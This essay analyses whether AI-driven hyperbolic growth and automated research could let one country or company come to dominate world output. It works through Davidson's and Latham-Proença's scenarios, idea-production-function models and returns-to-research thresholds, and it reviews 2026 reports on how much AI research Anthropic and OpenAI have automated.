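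In Forethought's post, Davidson accepts that a country with 90% of world output would eventually reach the limits of technology and stop growing, and that other countries would then catch up. But he thinks the leading country could make its lead permanent by taking unclaimed resources before the others catch up. His main example is energy from the sun, less than a billionth of which reaches the Earth. A country that could collect the rest might raise its output by a factor of a billion, provided that raw materials didn't run short.

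If countries divided the solar system in proportion to their output, the country with 90% of output would get 90% of the resources. The follower's output would then have a lower ceiling than the leader's, so catching up on technology would no longer make them equal. Davidson is unsure whether a country could take more than its proportional share. If a country with 60% of output could take more than 90% of the sun's energy, it would become dominant through the land grab and would need a much smaller lead from growth. If shares stay proportional, the land grab can only preserve a dominance that growth has already created. He also notes that other countries might anticipate the land grab and resist.

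The height of the ceiling determines how dominant the leader becomes. How long that dominance lasts depends on what the leader does before the follower reaches the ceiling. In the example, the leader has a little over three years to act.

### Leads measured in years

A head start can also be measured as a lag in time. If the follower is τ years behind on the same path, the ratio of the leader's output to the follower's equals the factor by which the leader's output grew over the last τ years. A 99% share therefore requires the leader's output to have grown 99-fold in that time. That is about 6.6 doublings, so the leader's average doubling time must be less than a sixth of the lag, or about eight weeks for a one-year lag and four weeks for a six-month lag.

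To convert a lead in output into a lead in time, take the difference between the two blow-up dates. The leader's is 1/(βg0) years away. The follower is growing at g0/Q0^β, so its date is Q0^β/(βg0) years away, and the lag is

τ = (Q0^β − 1)/(βg0)

With β = 1 and the leader growing at 3% a year, a 1% lead in output is a lead of about four months, and a 10% lead is 3.3 years. β hardly affects the conversion for leads this small, but it does for larger ones. If the leader is twice as large, the follower is 23 years behind under exponential growth, 28 years behind with β = 0.5 and 33 years behind with β = 1. The lag increases with β because a higher β means the leader grew more slowly in the past, so its output took longer to double.

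Davidson uses this conversion to justify his premise that output must eventually double every couple of years. In a footnote to Forethought's post, the leader begins with 50% more output than the follower, which at 3% growth puts it 14 years ahead. It stays 14 years ahead while both economies accelerate. Once output doubles every two years, 14 years contain seven doublings, so the leader is 128 times as large and has more than 99% of the total. (He treats past growth as a constant 3%. With β = 1 the lag would be nearly 17 years, which makes the condition slightly easier to meet.)

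Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill make a similar conversion in the Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?* They discuss why twice a rival's GDP could mean 30 years of technological advantage, which is within the range of 23 to 33 years above. They suggest that such an advantage could be enough for military dominance, so on their view a country might need far less than 99% of output.

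How many years ahead a given percentage lead in output puts the leader depends on how fast the economies are growing when the lead appears. A 10% lead puts the leader 3.3 years ahead when it grows at 3%, but only four months ahead when it already grows at 30%. In the isolated model, the lag in years then stays constant while the lead in output keeps growing. A lead gained before growth accelerates is therefore worth much more than an equal percentage lead gained during the acceleration.

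AI developers may be only months apart, so it matters how much advantage a short lead gives. A commenter on Forethought's post argues that if progress runs a hundred times faster than normal, a six-month lead equals a 50-year lead in military technology. He thinks this could let even a small country defeat a large one.

The same arithmetic gives a much weaker result for output. Fifty years of growth at 3% multiplies output by about 4.5, so the leader would have 82% of the total if the two economies were otherwise alike. For a six-month lag to produce a 99% share, the leader has to grow at more than 900% a year, about 300 times today's rate. The argument still supports the military claim, since fifty-year-old weapons can be hopeless against modern ones even when the economies behind them differ by only a factor of four or five. But it doesn't show that the leader would have a near-monopoly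 on output.

### A ten-year lag when growth levels off

When the ceiling is on the growth rate, as in Romer's model, rather than on output, the follower never catches up. The ratio of the leader's output to the follower's levels off at the factor by which the leader grows in one lag at the maximum rate.

*Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença 2026) works out a detailed case of this kind. The note estimates how much developing countries would lose if AI reached their economies late. It accompanies a calculator from Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy.

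Production in the model requires a list of tasks, all of which either people or machines can do. Firms give a task to a machine when the machine is cheaper. Quality-adjusted machine costs fall at a steady rate, so machines take over easy tasks before hard ones. The share of tasks done by machines follows an S-curve that takes 15 years to complete. Growth in the leading economies rises with that share from 2% a year to 18%, passing 7.7% at the halfway point.

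Automation comes later in a poorer country because labor is cheaper, so replacing it with machines saves less, and because machines cost more to run where credit is expensive, power is unreliable and engineers are scarce. If machine costs fall at the same rate everywhere, the delay is the same for every task. If those costs halve every three years and the ratio of machine costs to labor costs is ten times higher in the poorer country, the delay is 3 × log2(10), or about ten years.

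Latham-Proença then compares two versions of the same developing economy. In one, the boost from AI arrives at the same time as in the leading countries, and in the other it arrives ten years later. Both otherwise grow at 2.5% a year, which cancels out of the comparison. At any moment, the logarithm of the ratio of the early version's income to the late version's is the total boost that the early version received over the previous ten years.

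The ratio widens until year 25, when the late version also receives the full boost. The boost is 16 percentage points a year, the difference between 18% and 2%, so the ratio stops at

e^(0.16 × 10) = e^1.6 = 4.95

and stays there. If the two versions were separate regions of equal population, the early one would have about 83% of their combined output. To get to 99% after a ten-year delay, the boost would have to be 46 points a year instead of 16. With a 16-point boost, the delay would have to be almost 29 years.

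The formula doesn't include the length of the transition, so a faster transition makes the gap appear sooner but no larger, unless it also shortens the lag. Latham-Proença thinks it probably would, because falling machine costs drive both.

The two most uncertain inputs are the growth rate after full automation and the length of the lag. The 18% growth rate comes from simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, and Latham-Proença uses it as a benchmark, not a forecast. If machines do only half of the tasks that people now do, growth levels off at 7.7% and the ratio at about 1.8. If they do three-quarters, growth levels off at 12.1% and the ratio at about 2.7.

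The ten-year lag is based partly on how earlier technologies spread. Slow adopters got personal computers and the internet about six years after fast adopters, and mobile phones about eight years after. He adds a few years because poor countries also use new technologies less intensively. He regards lags of 15 and 20 years as real possibilities, and a 20-year lag would leave a ratio of about 25. If growth were also 30%, the highest value he tries, the ratio would be about 270 and the early region would have more than 99%. His model therefore produces near-total dominance only if both inputs are at the pessimistic end of his range.

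In his model, growth depends on how long ago automation began, while in the hyperbolic model it depends on the size of the economy. A small country that automated first would therefore pull away from a large one that automated later. Because the growth rate has a maximum, a small lead in time gives a small permanent lead in output. With the central figures, an economy that automates a year late stays only about 15% behind an otherwise identical one.

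The calculation stops at year 25, and Latham-Proença lists four things that could happen next. Growth could stay at its new rate, and the ratio would stay at 4.95. The boost could fade, and the gap would close because the late version would still be growing fast after the early version had slowed down. The same catch-up happens under a ceiling on output. The boost could keep growing, and the gap would grow with it, as in the hyperbolic model. Or the poorer country could outgrow the leaders, which he thinks would require growth to come from ideas that anyone can copy for free. Nothing in the model itself closes the gap, and he notes that automated research could keep growth rising instead of letting it settle at 18%.

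### One company against the rest of the world

Davidson's most extreme case is a single company that outgrows everyone else combined. In an appendix to Forethought's post, he imagines a company that automates AI research before its rivals and uses the resulting burst of progress to gain a monopoly on the best AI. It might keep the monopoly by buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying, or sabotaging its competitors. By then AI would do far more cognitive work than people, so the company would control nearly all of the world's cognitive work.

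Cognitive work doesn't produce much without factories, machines and robots, so the company would need more than half of the world's physical capital before a rival caught up in AI. Davidson puts the world's capital stock at about $400 trillion, or four times annual output, so spending even a trillion dollars a year would buy far too little. The company would instead have to build machines that build more machines.

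He generously supposes that the company obtains $1 trillion of capital and then has nine months to pass $400 trillion. It must grow 400-fold, which takes 8.6 doublings, or about one a month. Nine doublings would give it $512 trillion.

A ratio of 512 to 400 would still give the company only 56% of the total, but being ahead matters once its monopoly on better AI ends. Until then, the company grows faster because its better AI gives it a larger k in the two-region model. Once everyone has equally good AI, k is the same for both sides and the larger one grows faster. Davidson attributes this to producers getting better at making things by making more of them. If the rest of the world still has more capital at that point, it produces more, learns more and pulls ahead. If the company has more, it pulls ahead instead. Starting from 512 to 400 with β = 1, the company's output would have to rise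 another 350-fold for its share to reach 99%.

Davidson originally thought the company would probably not succeed. He expected physical capital to double about once a year just after AGI arrived, and at that speed $1 trillion becomes $1.7 trillion in nine months. *The industrial explosion* gives a similar estimate of about a year for robots that build robots, assuming abundant AI cognitive labor but current physical technology. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, so doubling in a year would still be a large acceleration.

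A more detailed estimate uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. *The AI industrial explosion part 3* uses the American tables for 2017 to estimate how fast the economy could reproduce itself if robots replaced all the workers. With today's production methods, it would double about once a year. But those methods were designed for expensive human workers, so the analysis then changes them. It removes offices and other things that exist only for people, brings ordinary factories closer to the best ones, and replaces durable machines with cheaper ones that wear out sooner. It also considers methods from as far back as 1947, which used more labor and less machinery. With these changes, the doubling time falls to between four and eight months.

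*The AI industrial explosion part 3* concludes that existing or past methods can't produce much faster growth. One reason is that when a factory takes about as long to build as the capital stock takes to double, making the factory more productive hardly speeds up growth. At doubling times of four to eight months, a 400-fold increase would take roughly three to six years, so the company's monopoly would have to last that long instead of nine months.

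New technology could shorten the doubling time. An engineer who commented on the analysis calculated that a self-copying machine shop could double in about five weeks, mostly because his design makes everything in it five times smaller and most industrial processes run faster at a small scale. He admits that a miniature economy would then have to build full-sized goods. A doubling time near one month therefore isn't obviously impossible, but his figure is a rough design calculation and nobody has built the machine shop.

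In a note later added to Forethought's post, Davidson says he had started counting time from the wrong point. He now thinks the relevant AI is the kind that exists after a software intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI software without needing more chips. He argues in the post's comments that rivals can match the company's AI only once that explosion has ended. The company therefore has until then to reach monthly doublings, with much better AI and more time to experiment with robots than he had assumed. As a result, he considers the one-company case more plausible than he did before.

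Other changes lowered the company's chances. He now thinks it would more likely have about $250 billion of capital and a six-month lead than $1 trillion and nine months, with robots doubling about once a month and then faster. But the rest of the world probably wouldn't devote all of its capital to growth either, which helps the company. Overall, he would still bet against the company.

The result depends on how quickly the doublings speed up. If capital doubles once a month, $250 billion becomes $16 trillion in six months, which is 4% of the rest of the world's $400 trillion. Another commenter suggested that the rate of doubling might double with every three doublings of capital, which is hyperbolic growth with β = 1/3. In that case the company passes $400 trillion in about four months, two months before its lead ends.

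## How AI labor makes research effort accumulable

In the equation g = kY^β, a larger economy grows faster, but the equation doesn't specify the mechanism. In the past, more output supported more people, who produced more ideas, which raised output again. This loop broke when birth rates fell. AI could restore it, because a region can use its output to buy AI systems. In Davidson's description of the new loop, more ideas lead to more output, which leads to more AI systems, which produce more ideas.

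An input is accumulable if an economy can get more of it by investing output. Machines are accumulable, but human researchers no longer are. To see what changes when research effort becomes accumulable, we need a rule for how research turns into technology.

### The idea production function

The rule that growth economists generally use is the idea production function:

A' = cE^λA^φ

Here A is the level of technology, A' is how fast it rises, E is research effort (for now, the number of researchers), and c is a constant that sets the scale.

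The exponent λ determines how much extra researchers add to progress. With λ = 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress in a year. Economists usually put λ below 1, because two laboratories may chase the same discovery and because some experiments can't begin until others have finished. With λ = 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises progress by 41%, and doubling progress takes four times as many researchers.

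The exponent φ describes how existing technology affects further research. It is positive if old discoveries help people make new ones, and negative if the easy discoveries have gone and only hard ones remain. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology:

g_A = cE^λ/A^(1−φ)

If φ is exactly 1, a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing at a constant rate forever. If φ is below 1, the same researchers produce slower and slower percentage growth as technology advances. Economists describe this as ideas getting harder to find, and it can happen even when φ is positive and every discovery helps with the next.

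The returns to research, r = λ/(1−φ), are the number of times technology eventually doubles when research effort doubles once. In their review of the literature on AI and growth, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised September 2025), Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate of about 1/3 for the whole economy. At that value, doubling technology takes eight times as much research effort.

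### Two regions with human researchers

In 1995, Charles Jones built the standard model with φ below 1. Economists call it semi-endogenous because research drives growth, but the long-run growth rate depends on population growth, which the model takes as given.

Suppose that a region always employs the same fraction of its people in research and that its population grows at a rate n. The growth rate of technology is constant only if the top and bottom of cE^λ/A^(1−φ) grow equally fast, which means λn = (1−φ)g_A. So the long-run growth rate is

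g_A = λn/(1−φ) = rn

In a region growing faster than this, the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster than the number of researchers, so growth slows. A region growing more slowly speeds up. With r = 1/3 and population growing at 1% a year, technology grows at a third of a percent a year in the long run. If population stops growing, technology still advances, but its growth rate falls toward zero.

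Two isolated regions with the same population growth therefore end up with the same growth rate, whichever started ahead. We can also see what happens to the lead itself. From the idea production function, A^(1−φ) rises each year by (1−φ)cE^λ, an amount that doesn't depend on A. If the two regions have equally many researchers, the difference

A_L^(1−φ) − A_F^(1−φ)

never changes, where A_L and A_F are the technology levels of the leader and the follower. Hyperbolic growth also had a constant difference, between two quantities that were both shrinking to zero, so the difference came to matter more and more. Here the exponent is positive and both quantities grow without limit, so a fixed difference between them matters less and less. The ratio of the two technology levels tends to one.

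A technology lead can take a long time to fade. Let λ = 1 and φ = −2, which gives r = 1/3, and let both populations grow at 1% a year. If the leader starts with technology 50% ahead of a follower that is already on its long-run path, the leader is still 23% ahead after a century, 10% ahead after two centuries and 4% ahead after three.

A difference in population leaves a permanent gap. In the long run A^(1−φ) is proportional to E^λ, and research effort is proportional to population, so the ratio of technology levels settles at

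(L_L/L_F)^(λ/(1−φ))

where L_L and L_F are the two populations. With r = 1/3, a region with twice as many people ends up with technology 26% more advanced. If output is technology multiplied by the number of workers, its total output is about 2.5 times as large, or 72% of the combined total. To have 99%, it would need 31 times the follower's population.

### From output to AI researchers

AI labor changes this model by changing what E consists of. Suppose that AI systems can do all the work of a human researcher. The number of AI researchers a region can run is then its total computing power divided by the computing power that each one needs, and the region can improve both numbers:

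1. It spends part of its output on chips. As output grows, so does the number of chips it can buy.
2. Each chip runs AI researchers. More advanced chips run more of them for the same money.
3. Some of those researchers improve the software, so that each AI researcher needs less computing power and the same chips can run more of them.

Research effort therefore grows with output. Through the third step, it also grows directly with technology, even if the number of chips stays fixed. Neither effect depends on the birth rate.

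Trammell and Korinek use one estimate of the human brain's computing speed, roughly 10^15 computations a second. At that speed, if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That computing capacity has doubled about every ten months for six years, whereas a population growing at 1% a year takes 70 years to double.

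Efficiency would add to this. Trammell and Korinek also cite a finding that the computing power needed for a given AI capability has roughly halved each year. If both trends continued, the number of AI researchers that the world could run would rise about 4.6-fold a year. (The trends depended on rapidly growing investment and on a growing human workforce, so they may not continue.)

Now put this into the idea production function. Take the case in which AI can do research but people still do the rest of the work, so that output is AL. If the region spends a constant share of output on chips, research effort is proportional to AL, and

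g_A ∝ (AL)^λ/A^(1−φ) = A^(λ−(1−φ)) L^λ

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Technology now has two opposite effects on its own growth. It makes further ideas harder to find, as before, and it also raises output, which pays for more research. In this simple case the second effect wins, and growth accelerates even with a constant population, when r is above 1. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek have generalized the condition to include better chips and better software.

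If r is below 1, research automation still raises the long-run growth rate, from rn to rn/(1−r). With r = 1/3 and 1% population growth, the rate rises from 0.33% to 0.5% a year, which is faster but not explosive. An initial lead in technology still fades, but automation widens the permanent gap left by a difference in population, because the region with more people has more output, buys more chips and so does more research per person. The exponent on the population ratio rises from r to r/(1−r). The table shows the long-run result when the leader has twice as many people.

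| Returns to research (r) | Technology ratio, human researchers | Leader's share of output | Technology ratio, AI researchers | Leader's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.26 | 72% | 1.41 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.52 | 75% | 2.83 | 85% |
| 0.8 | 1.74 | 78% | 16 | 97% |
| 0.9 | 1.87 | 79% | 512 | 99.9% |

A region can become almost totally dominant even if its growth doesn't accelerate. With r at 0.9, a region with twice the population ends up with almost all output, although its growth rate settles at a constant. This takes centuries if population grows at 1% a year, and the leader must have more people, because a lead in technology alone still disappears.

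Growth would also surge at the start. Information processing equipment accounts for less than 2% of American GDP, so Trammell and Korinek expect that automating research would allow a large, temporary increase in research effort as money moved into chips. A region can make this shift only once, because it can't spend more than its whole output. But they point out that the surge could bring forward the machines that automate everything else, in which case its effects would be permanent.

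AI labor may change the exponents too. Human research is divided among separate brains that communicate slowly, while a larger budget for AI research could pay for larger systems as well as more of them. Larger systems might raise λ, and they might also raise φ if ideas get harder to find partly because no human can keep enough existing ideas in mind to combine them. A region could also run many copies of its best AI researcher, whereas hiring more people usually means hiring less talented ones. Nobody has data on research by AI alone, so r has to be estimated from human research, and those estimates may be too low for AI.

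### Automating production or research

Trammell and Korinek distinguish automating production, in which machines make goods and other machines, from automating research. The two affect regions differently.

If machines can do all productive work but technology is fixed, output is proportional to the number of machines. A region that invests a constant share of its output then grows exponentially, at a rate that depends on how many machines each machine can build in a year. That rate could be much higher than today's, but it doesn't depend on the region's size, so two regions that differ only in size keep the same ratio of outputs.

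If land and other natural resources have a 5% share in production (the fixed-factor share, ν) and technology improves at a steady rate g_A, then after production is automated, output grows at g_A/ν, or twenty times as fast as technology. Before automation, when capital's share is about a third, output grows only 1.5 times as fast as technology. So if technology improves by 1% a year, automating production raises growth from 1.5% to a constant 20% a year.

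In this version a lead in machines eventually fades, because each extra machine has slightly less land to work with. But at 20% growth and 5% annual depreciation, the gap takes about 55 years to halve on a logarithmic scale, and by then output has grown by a factor of tens of thousands. The ratio is therefore effectively constant here too.

If technology keeps improving and no fixed input limits production, each year a machine can build more machines than it could the year before. Growth therefore accelerates, but output never becomes infinite at a finite date. The acceleration comes from the passage of time rather than from the size of the economy, so two regions with the same technology speed up together and the ratio of their outputs still doesn't change.

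A region with permanently better technology would pull away from the other, but only after an enormous amount of growth. If both regions start with the same number of machines and the leader's are always 10% more productive, the leader's stock of machines must grow more than 10^21-fold before it produces 99% of combined output. Automated production lets both regions grow quickly, so it does little to separate them.

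When research is automated as well, technology no longer improves at the same rate everywhere. A region with 10% more machines can run 10% more AI researchers, so its technology improves faster. Better technology lets each machine build more machines, some of which then do research. The region's growth rate therefore rises with its own size, as in the two-region model. Trammell and Korinek find that growth becomes hyperbolic if machines can do all production and no input is fixed, no matter how quickly ideas get harder to find.

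With people in place of machines, the same equations describe a world in which population grows in proportion to output. The economist Michael Kremer used such a model in 1993 to explain why population growth accelerated over a million years. In that sense, AI researchers would take the place of the extra people in the doomsday equation.

In some models, automated research doesn't make growth explode. For example, progress may depend on experiments that must happen one after another. Extra researchers then raise the growth rate only up to some maximum, which AI helps a region reach sooner but doesn't raise. Under either this limit or Romer's ceiling on research, the ratio between two regions stops rising at a finite level. But the maximum might rise as technology improves, since faster computers shorten many experiments, and Trammell and Korinek say we can only speculate about how much.

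A second possibility is that research needs information that only economic activity generates. AI systems learned much of what they know from the internet, and further progress may require records of what people and machines learn while working. In that case, the size of a small region's economy would limit its research even if it had a great many chips.

Finally, weak incentives could hold back research. A company profits from an invention only until someone makes a better one. If inventions arrive faster and faster, each is profitable for less time, and companies stop paying for research well before growth explodes. In one model that Trammell and Korinek describe, partial automation of research even slows growth. I expect this to restrain private companies more than a government trying to outgrow a rival, since a government can pay for research that earns no profit.

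### How much research AI did by late 2026

Research effort is fully accumulable only if chips can replace researchers. If AI only makes researchers faster, some step still needs a person, and buying more chips eventually achieves little. So it matters both how much of the work AI does and whether it can do all of it.

The most detailed figures are self-reported by AI companies. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes Claude, published an R&D Automation Index that rates research tasks from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports that in August Claude worked at AL4 on 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above,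 and none was at AL5.

Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks sampled from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how the company carries out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings, so Anthropic was using its own product to evaluate that product.

Even if the ratings are right, a 26% share translates into a modest speedup. If AI did that share of the work instantly and nothing else changed, the whole would take about three-quarters as long, a speedup of 1.35. AI help with the other tasks would increase the speedup, and time spent supervising AI would reduce it. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, which holds that the parts of a process that haven't sped up determine how fast the whole can go. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80%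 of its own code* reports the same limit at Anthropic, where human review of code became the bottleneck once Claude was writing most of it.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released its own measurements the same month in *Research acceleration* (2026). The company announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' time for every workday of their own. Before June, the agents' total work time had been less than the staff's.

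OpenAI reports that its median researcher was using more than $600 of AI computation a day at the rates it charges customers, and the top tenth more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that is more than $150,000 and $1.75 million a year, respectively. This spending is an example of accumulable research effort, since the company can increase it without finding another researcher.

The agents needed at least one human intervention in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of their output. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities. It calls the measurements preliminary and expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the important bottlenecks.

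None of these figures measures how much faster AI itself is improving. Anthropic has estimated this in the system cards it publishes on each new model's capabilities and risks. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Anthropic put the speedup at 1.5 times or more in the card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, and at about 1.7 times in the later card for Haiku 5.5.

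For an outside check in November, Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, examine internal data and interview staff for eleven weeks. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's estimate is higher than the Haiku card's because it included unreleased models.

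METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If that estimate is right, AI alone made progress 1.8 times as fast. In the idea production function, research effort was then 1.8 times what it would have been without AI if λ = 1, or 3.2 times if λ = 0.5. This conversion is rough because a score on a set of benchmarks isn't the same as the level of technology A.

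The estimate is fragile. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to redact confidential information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had much better access than the public, but readers have to take its judgment on trust.

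Staff surveys gave far higher numbers. Anthropic employees estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. In July, METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) had modeled what it meant for productivity that Anthropic's staff were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. In every model he tried, coding agents had at least doubled a researcher's effective output, provided that the new code was as good as the old. He presents this as his own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagree.

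METR's report describes AI as a very good assistant that can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) adds that Anthropic's researchers described signs that AI could do so soon. By late 2026, then, the leading AI companies could buy a good deal of extra research effort from AI, but they still needed human researchers.

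These companies also do one kind of research, while a region's growth depends on technology in general. When Trammell and Korinek revised their review in September 2025, they found no sign of AI in the overall growth rate, and machines still complemented workers more than they replaced them. They add that this is weak evidence against an acceleration that begins in research, because economic statistics would give little warning of one.

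METR looked for bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration at Anthropic within the next twelve months, including shortages of computing power and data, and found no convincing evidence of any. It isn't confident in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the eleven weeks.

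## The returns-to-research threshold

Automated research makes growth accelerate when the returns to research, r = λ/(1−φ), exceed a threshold that depends on what else the region can accumulate. A region that can only improve the software on a fixed number of chips needs r above 1. If a region's machines can build more machines, r only needs to exceed the fixed-factor share ν, which may be as low as 0.05.

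### Better software on the same chips

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning the amount of AI work that a unit of computing power yields, and let C be the region's computing power. If AI does all the software research, research effort is E = AC. The idea production function A' = cE^λA^φ then becomes

A' = cC^λ A^(λ+φ)

and dividing by A gives the growth rate of software:

g_A = cC^λ A^(λ−(1−φ))

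With C constant, growth speeds up as software improves if λ is larger than 1−φ, which is the same as r above 1. This is the hyperbolic equation g = kY^β with software in place of output, cC^λ in place of k, and a feedback exponent of

β = λ − (1−φ) = λ(1 − 1/r)

With λ = 1, an r of 2 gives β = 0.5 and an r of 1.2 gives β = 0.17.

Suppose software efficiency doubles. The region now has twice as many researchers, and their work eventually doubles software efficiency another r times. If r is 1.2, each doubling leads to 1.2 more, so the gains grow from round to round, whereas they shrink if r is 0.8. The software intelligence explosion that Davidson's one-company case relied on requires r to be above 1.

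### Machines that build more machines

Now let AI and robots do all the work in production as well as in research. Output is Y = AK^(1−ν), where A is technology in general, K is the stock of machines (including chips) and ν is the weight of land and other inputs that investment can't increase. The region invests a fraction s of its output, so

K' = sAK^(1−ν)

and research effort E is proportional to K. Dividing by K gives the growth rate of the stock of machines, sA/K^ν. Each 1% increase in machines slows this growth rate by ν%, because each machine has less land to work with, while each 1% improvement in technology speeds it up by 1%. A 1% increase in machines also means 1% more research, which eventually improves technology by r%. So growth accelerates if r is above ν.

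The second threshold is lower because research only has to make up for the fact that land doesn't grow. With a fixed number of chips, every additional AI researcher has to come from better software. In this model, machines can make more machines even without better technology, and the returns to doing so are nearly constant because every input except land grows together. If ν is 5%, the economy-wide estimate of r = 1/3 is more than six times the threshold.

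Passing this threshold doesn't make the feedback strong. Near the blow-up date, output in this model follows a hyperbolic path with

1/β = 1 + (2−φ)/(λ − ν(1−φ))

With λ = 1, φ = −2 (so r = 1/3) and ν = 0.05, β is about 0.175. Once two isolated regions have both settled on this path, a region that is 10% larger than the other must grow more than 40-billion-fold to reach 99% of their combined output, and a region that is twice as large must grow about 400,000-fold. The threshold also assumes that machines can do every physical job.

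### Two regions with fixed chips

In the software case, a region can now have a head start in software, in chips or in both. The table assumes that neither region copies the other's software.

| Returns to software research | Growth on fixed chips | Equal chips, one region's software ahead | Leader has more chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| r above 1 | Speeds up | Software ratio goes to infinity by a finite date | The region with the higher initial growth rate ends up far ahead |
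| r = 1 | Constant | Ratio never changes | Leader pulls away, with no final date |
| r below 1 | Slows down | Ratio tends to one | Ratio settles at (C_L/C_F)^(r/(1−r)) |

When r is just above 1, a software lead grows without bound, but slowly relative to the improvement in the leader's software. With λ = 1 and r = 1.2, a leader whose software starts out twice as good as the follower's must improve it roughly 690,000-fold before it is 99 times as good. With r = 2, reaching the same lead takes a 467-fold improvement.

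The follower can also overtake by having more chips. Since the growth rate is cC^λA^β, the follower needs more than Q^(1−1/r) times the leader's computing power, where Q is now the ratio of the leader's software efficiency to the follower's. If its software is half as efficient, it needs about 12% more computing power at r = 1.2 and about 41% more at r = 2.

At r = 1, software grows at the constant rate cC^λ. If two regions have equal computing power, the ratio of their software levels stays constant. If one has twice as much computing power and λ = 0.5, its software grows 41% faster. When the follower's software doubles every year, the ratio doubles about every two and a half years.

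Below r = 1, a software lead fades. With λ = 1 and r = 0.8, a region that starts with software twice as good is only 23% ahead by the time its software has improved a hundredfold. A difference in chips leaves a permanent gap in software, with the same exponent that population had when AI did only research. A region with twice the computing power ends up with software that is twice as good if r is 0.5, and 16 times as good if r is 0.8. In the second case, the leader has 32 times as much AI labor, or 97% of the combined total, even though growth slows in both regions. If r is near 1, a moderate advantage in chips matters more than a fairly large advantage in software.

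### Several feedback loops in one economy

Real economies would improve software, design better chips and build more of them at the same time. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026, National Bureau of Economic Research working paper) models this as an innovation network, in which progress in one research sector makes research in others more productive. The model has a technological feedback loop between research sectors and an economic one, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together outweigh diminishing returns to ideas.

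Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give the exact condition. List everything that accumulates, such as software, chips and data. For each pair of items, ask by what percentage the first accumulates faster when there is 1% more of the second. Arrange the answers in a matrix. Growth accelerates if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue is above 1. (This is the factor by which repeated rounds of feedback eventually multiply everything on the list.)

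Both thresholds follow from this rule. With fixed chips, the matrix is the single number λ+φ, which is above 1 when r is above 1. For machines that build machines, it has two rows:

| | 1% more technology | 1% more machines |
|---|---|---|
| Technology accumulates faster by | φ% | λ% |
| Machines accumulate faster by | 1% | (1−ν)% |

When φ < 1, the dominant eigenvalue exceeds 1 if λ > ν(1−φ), or equivalently if r > ν.

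A simplified version with partial automation shows how the loops add up. Suppose AI does a fraction f of the tasks in every sector, and the total amount of AI labor depends on the number of chips, the quality of each chip and the efficiency of the software. Let AI labor double once. The effective workforce in each sector then doubles f times, so with f = 0.1 it grows by 7%. This has three effects on AI labor:

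1. Software doubles r_S × f times, where r_S is the returns to software research.
2. Chip technology doubles r_H × f times, where r_H is the returns to chip research.
3. Output doubles f times because of the extra labor, and another r_B × f/w times because of better technology in general, where r_B is the economy-wide returns to research and w is labor's share of income. The number of chips the economy can buy rises in step with output.

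Growth explodes if these add up to more than the one doubling that started the process:

f(1 + r_S + r_H + r_B/w) > 1

For software, Cunningham and colleagues use r_S of about 1. For chips, Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) gives a recent historical value of about 5. With r_B = 1/3 and w = 2/3, the bracketed term is 7.5, so AI has to do a little over 13% of tasks to reach the threshold.

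That matches the 13% that Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report from their own calibration in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column for general readers. They add that automating 8% of tasks would already double the long-run growth rate. Automating a task in chip research also contributes several times as much to an explosion as automating one in final goods production, because r_H is so high.

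In the paper's best-known simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks everywhere else, and output reaches a singularity within six years. In the simplified formula, this mix adds up to 1 + 0.05 × 6.5, or about 1.33. About three-quarters of that sum comes from software, so the result depends mainly on r_S. If r_S were 0.6 instead of 1, the sum would be 0.93 and growth wouldn't explode. The 13% figure depends more on chips. If r_H fell from 5 to 1, perhaps because chips were approaching physical limits, AI would have to do 29% of tasks instead of 13%.

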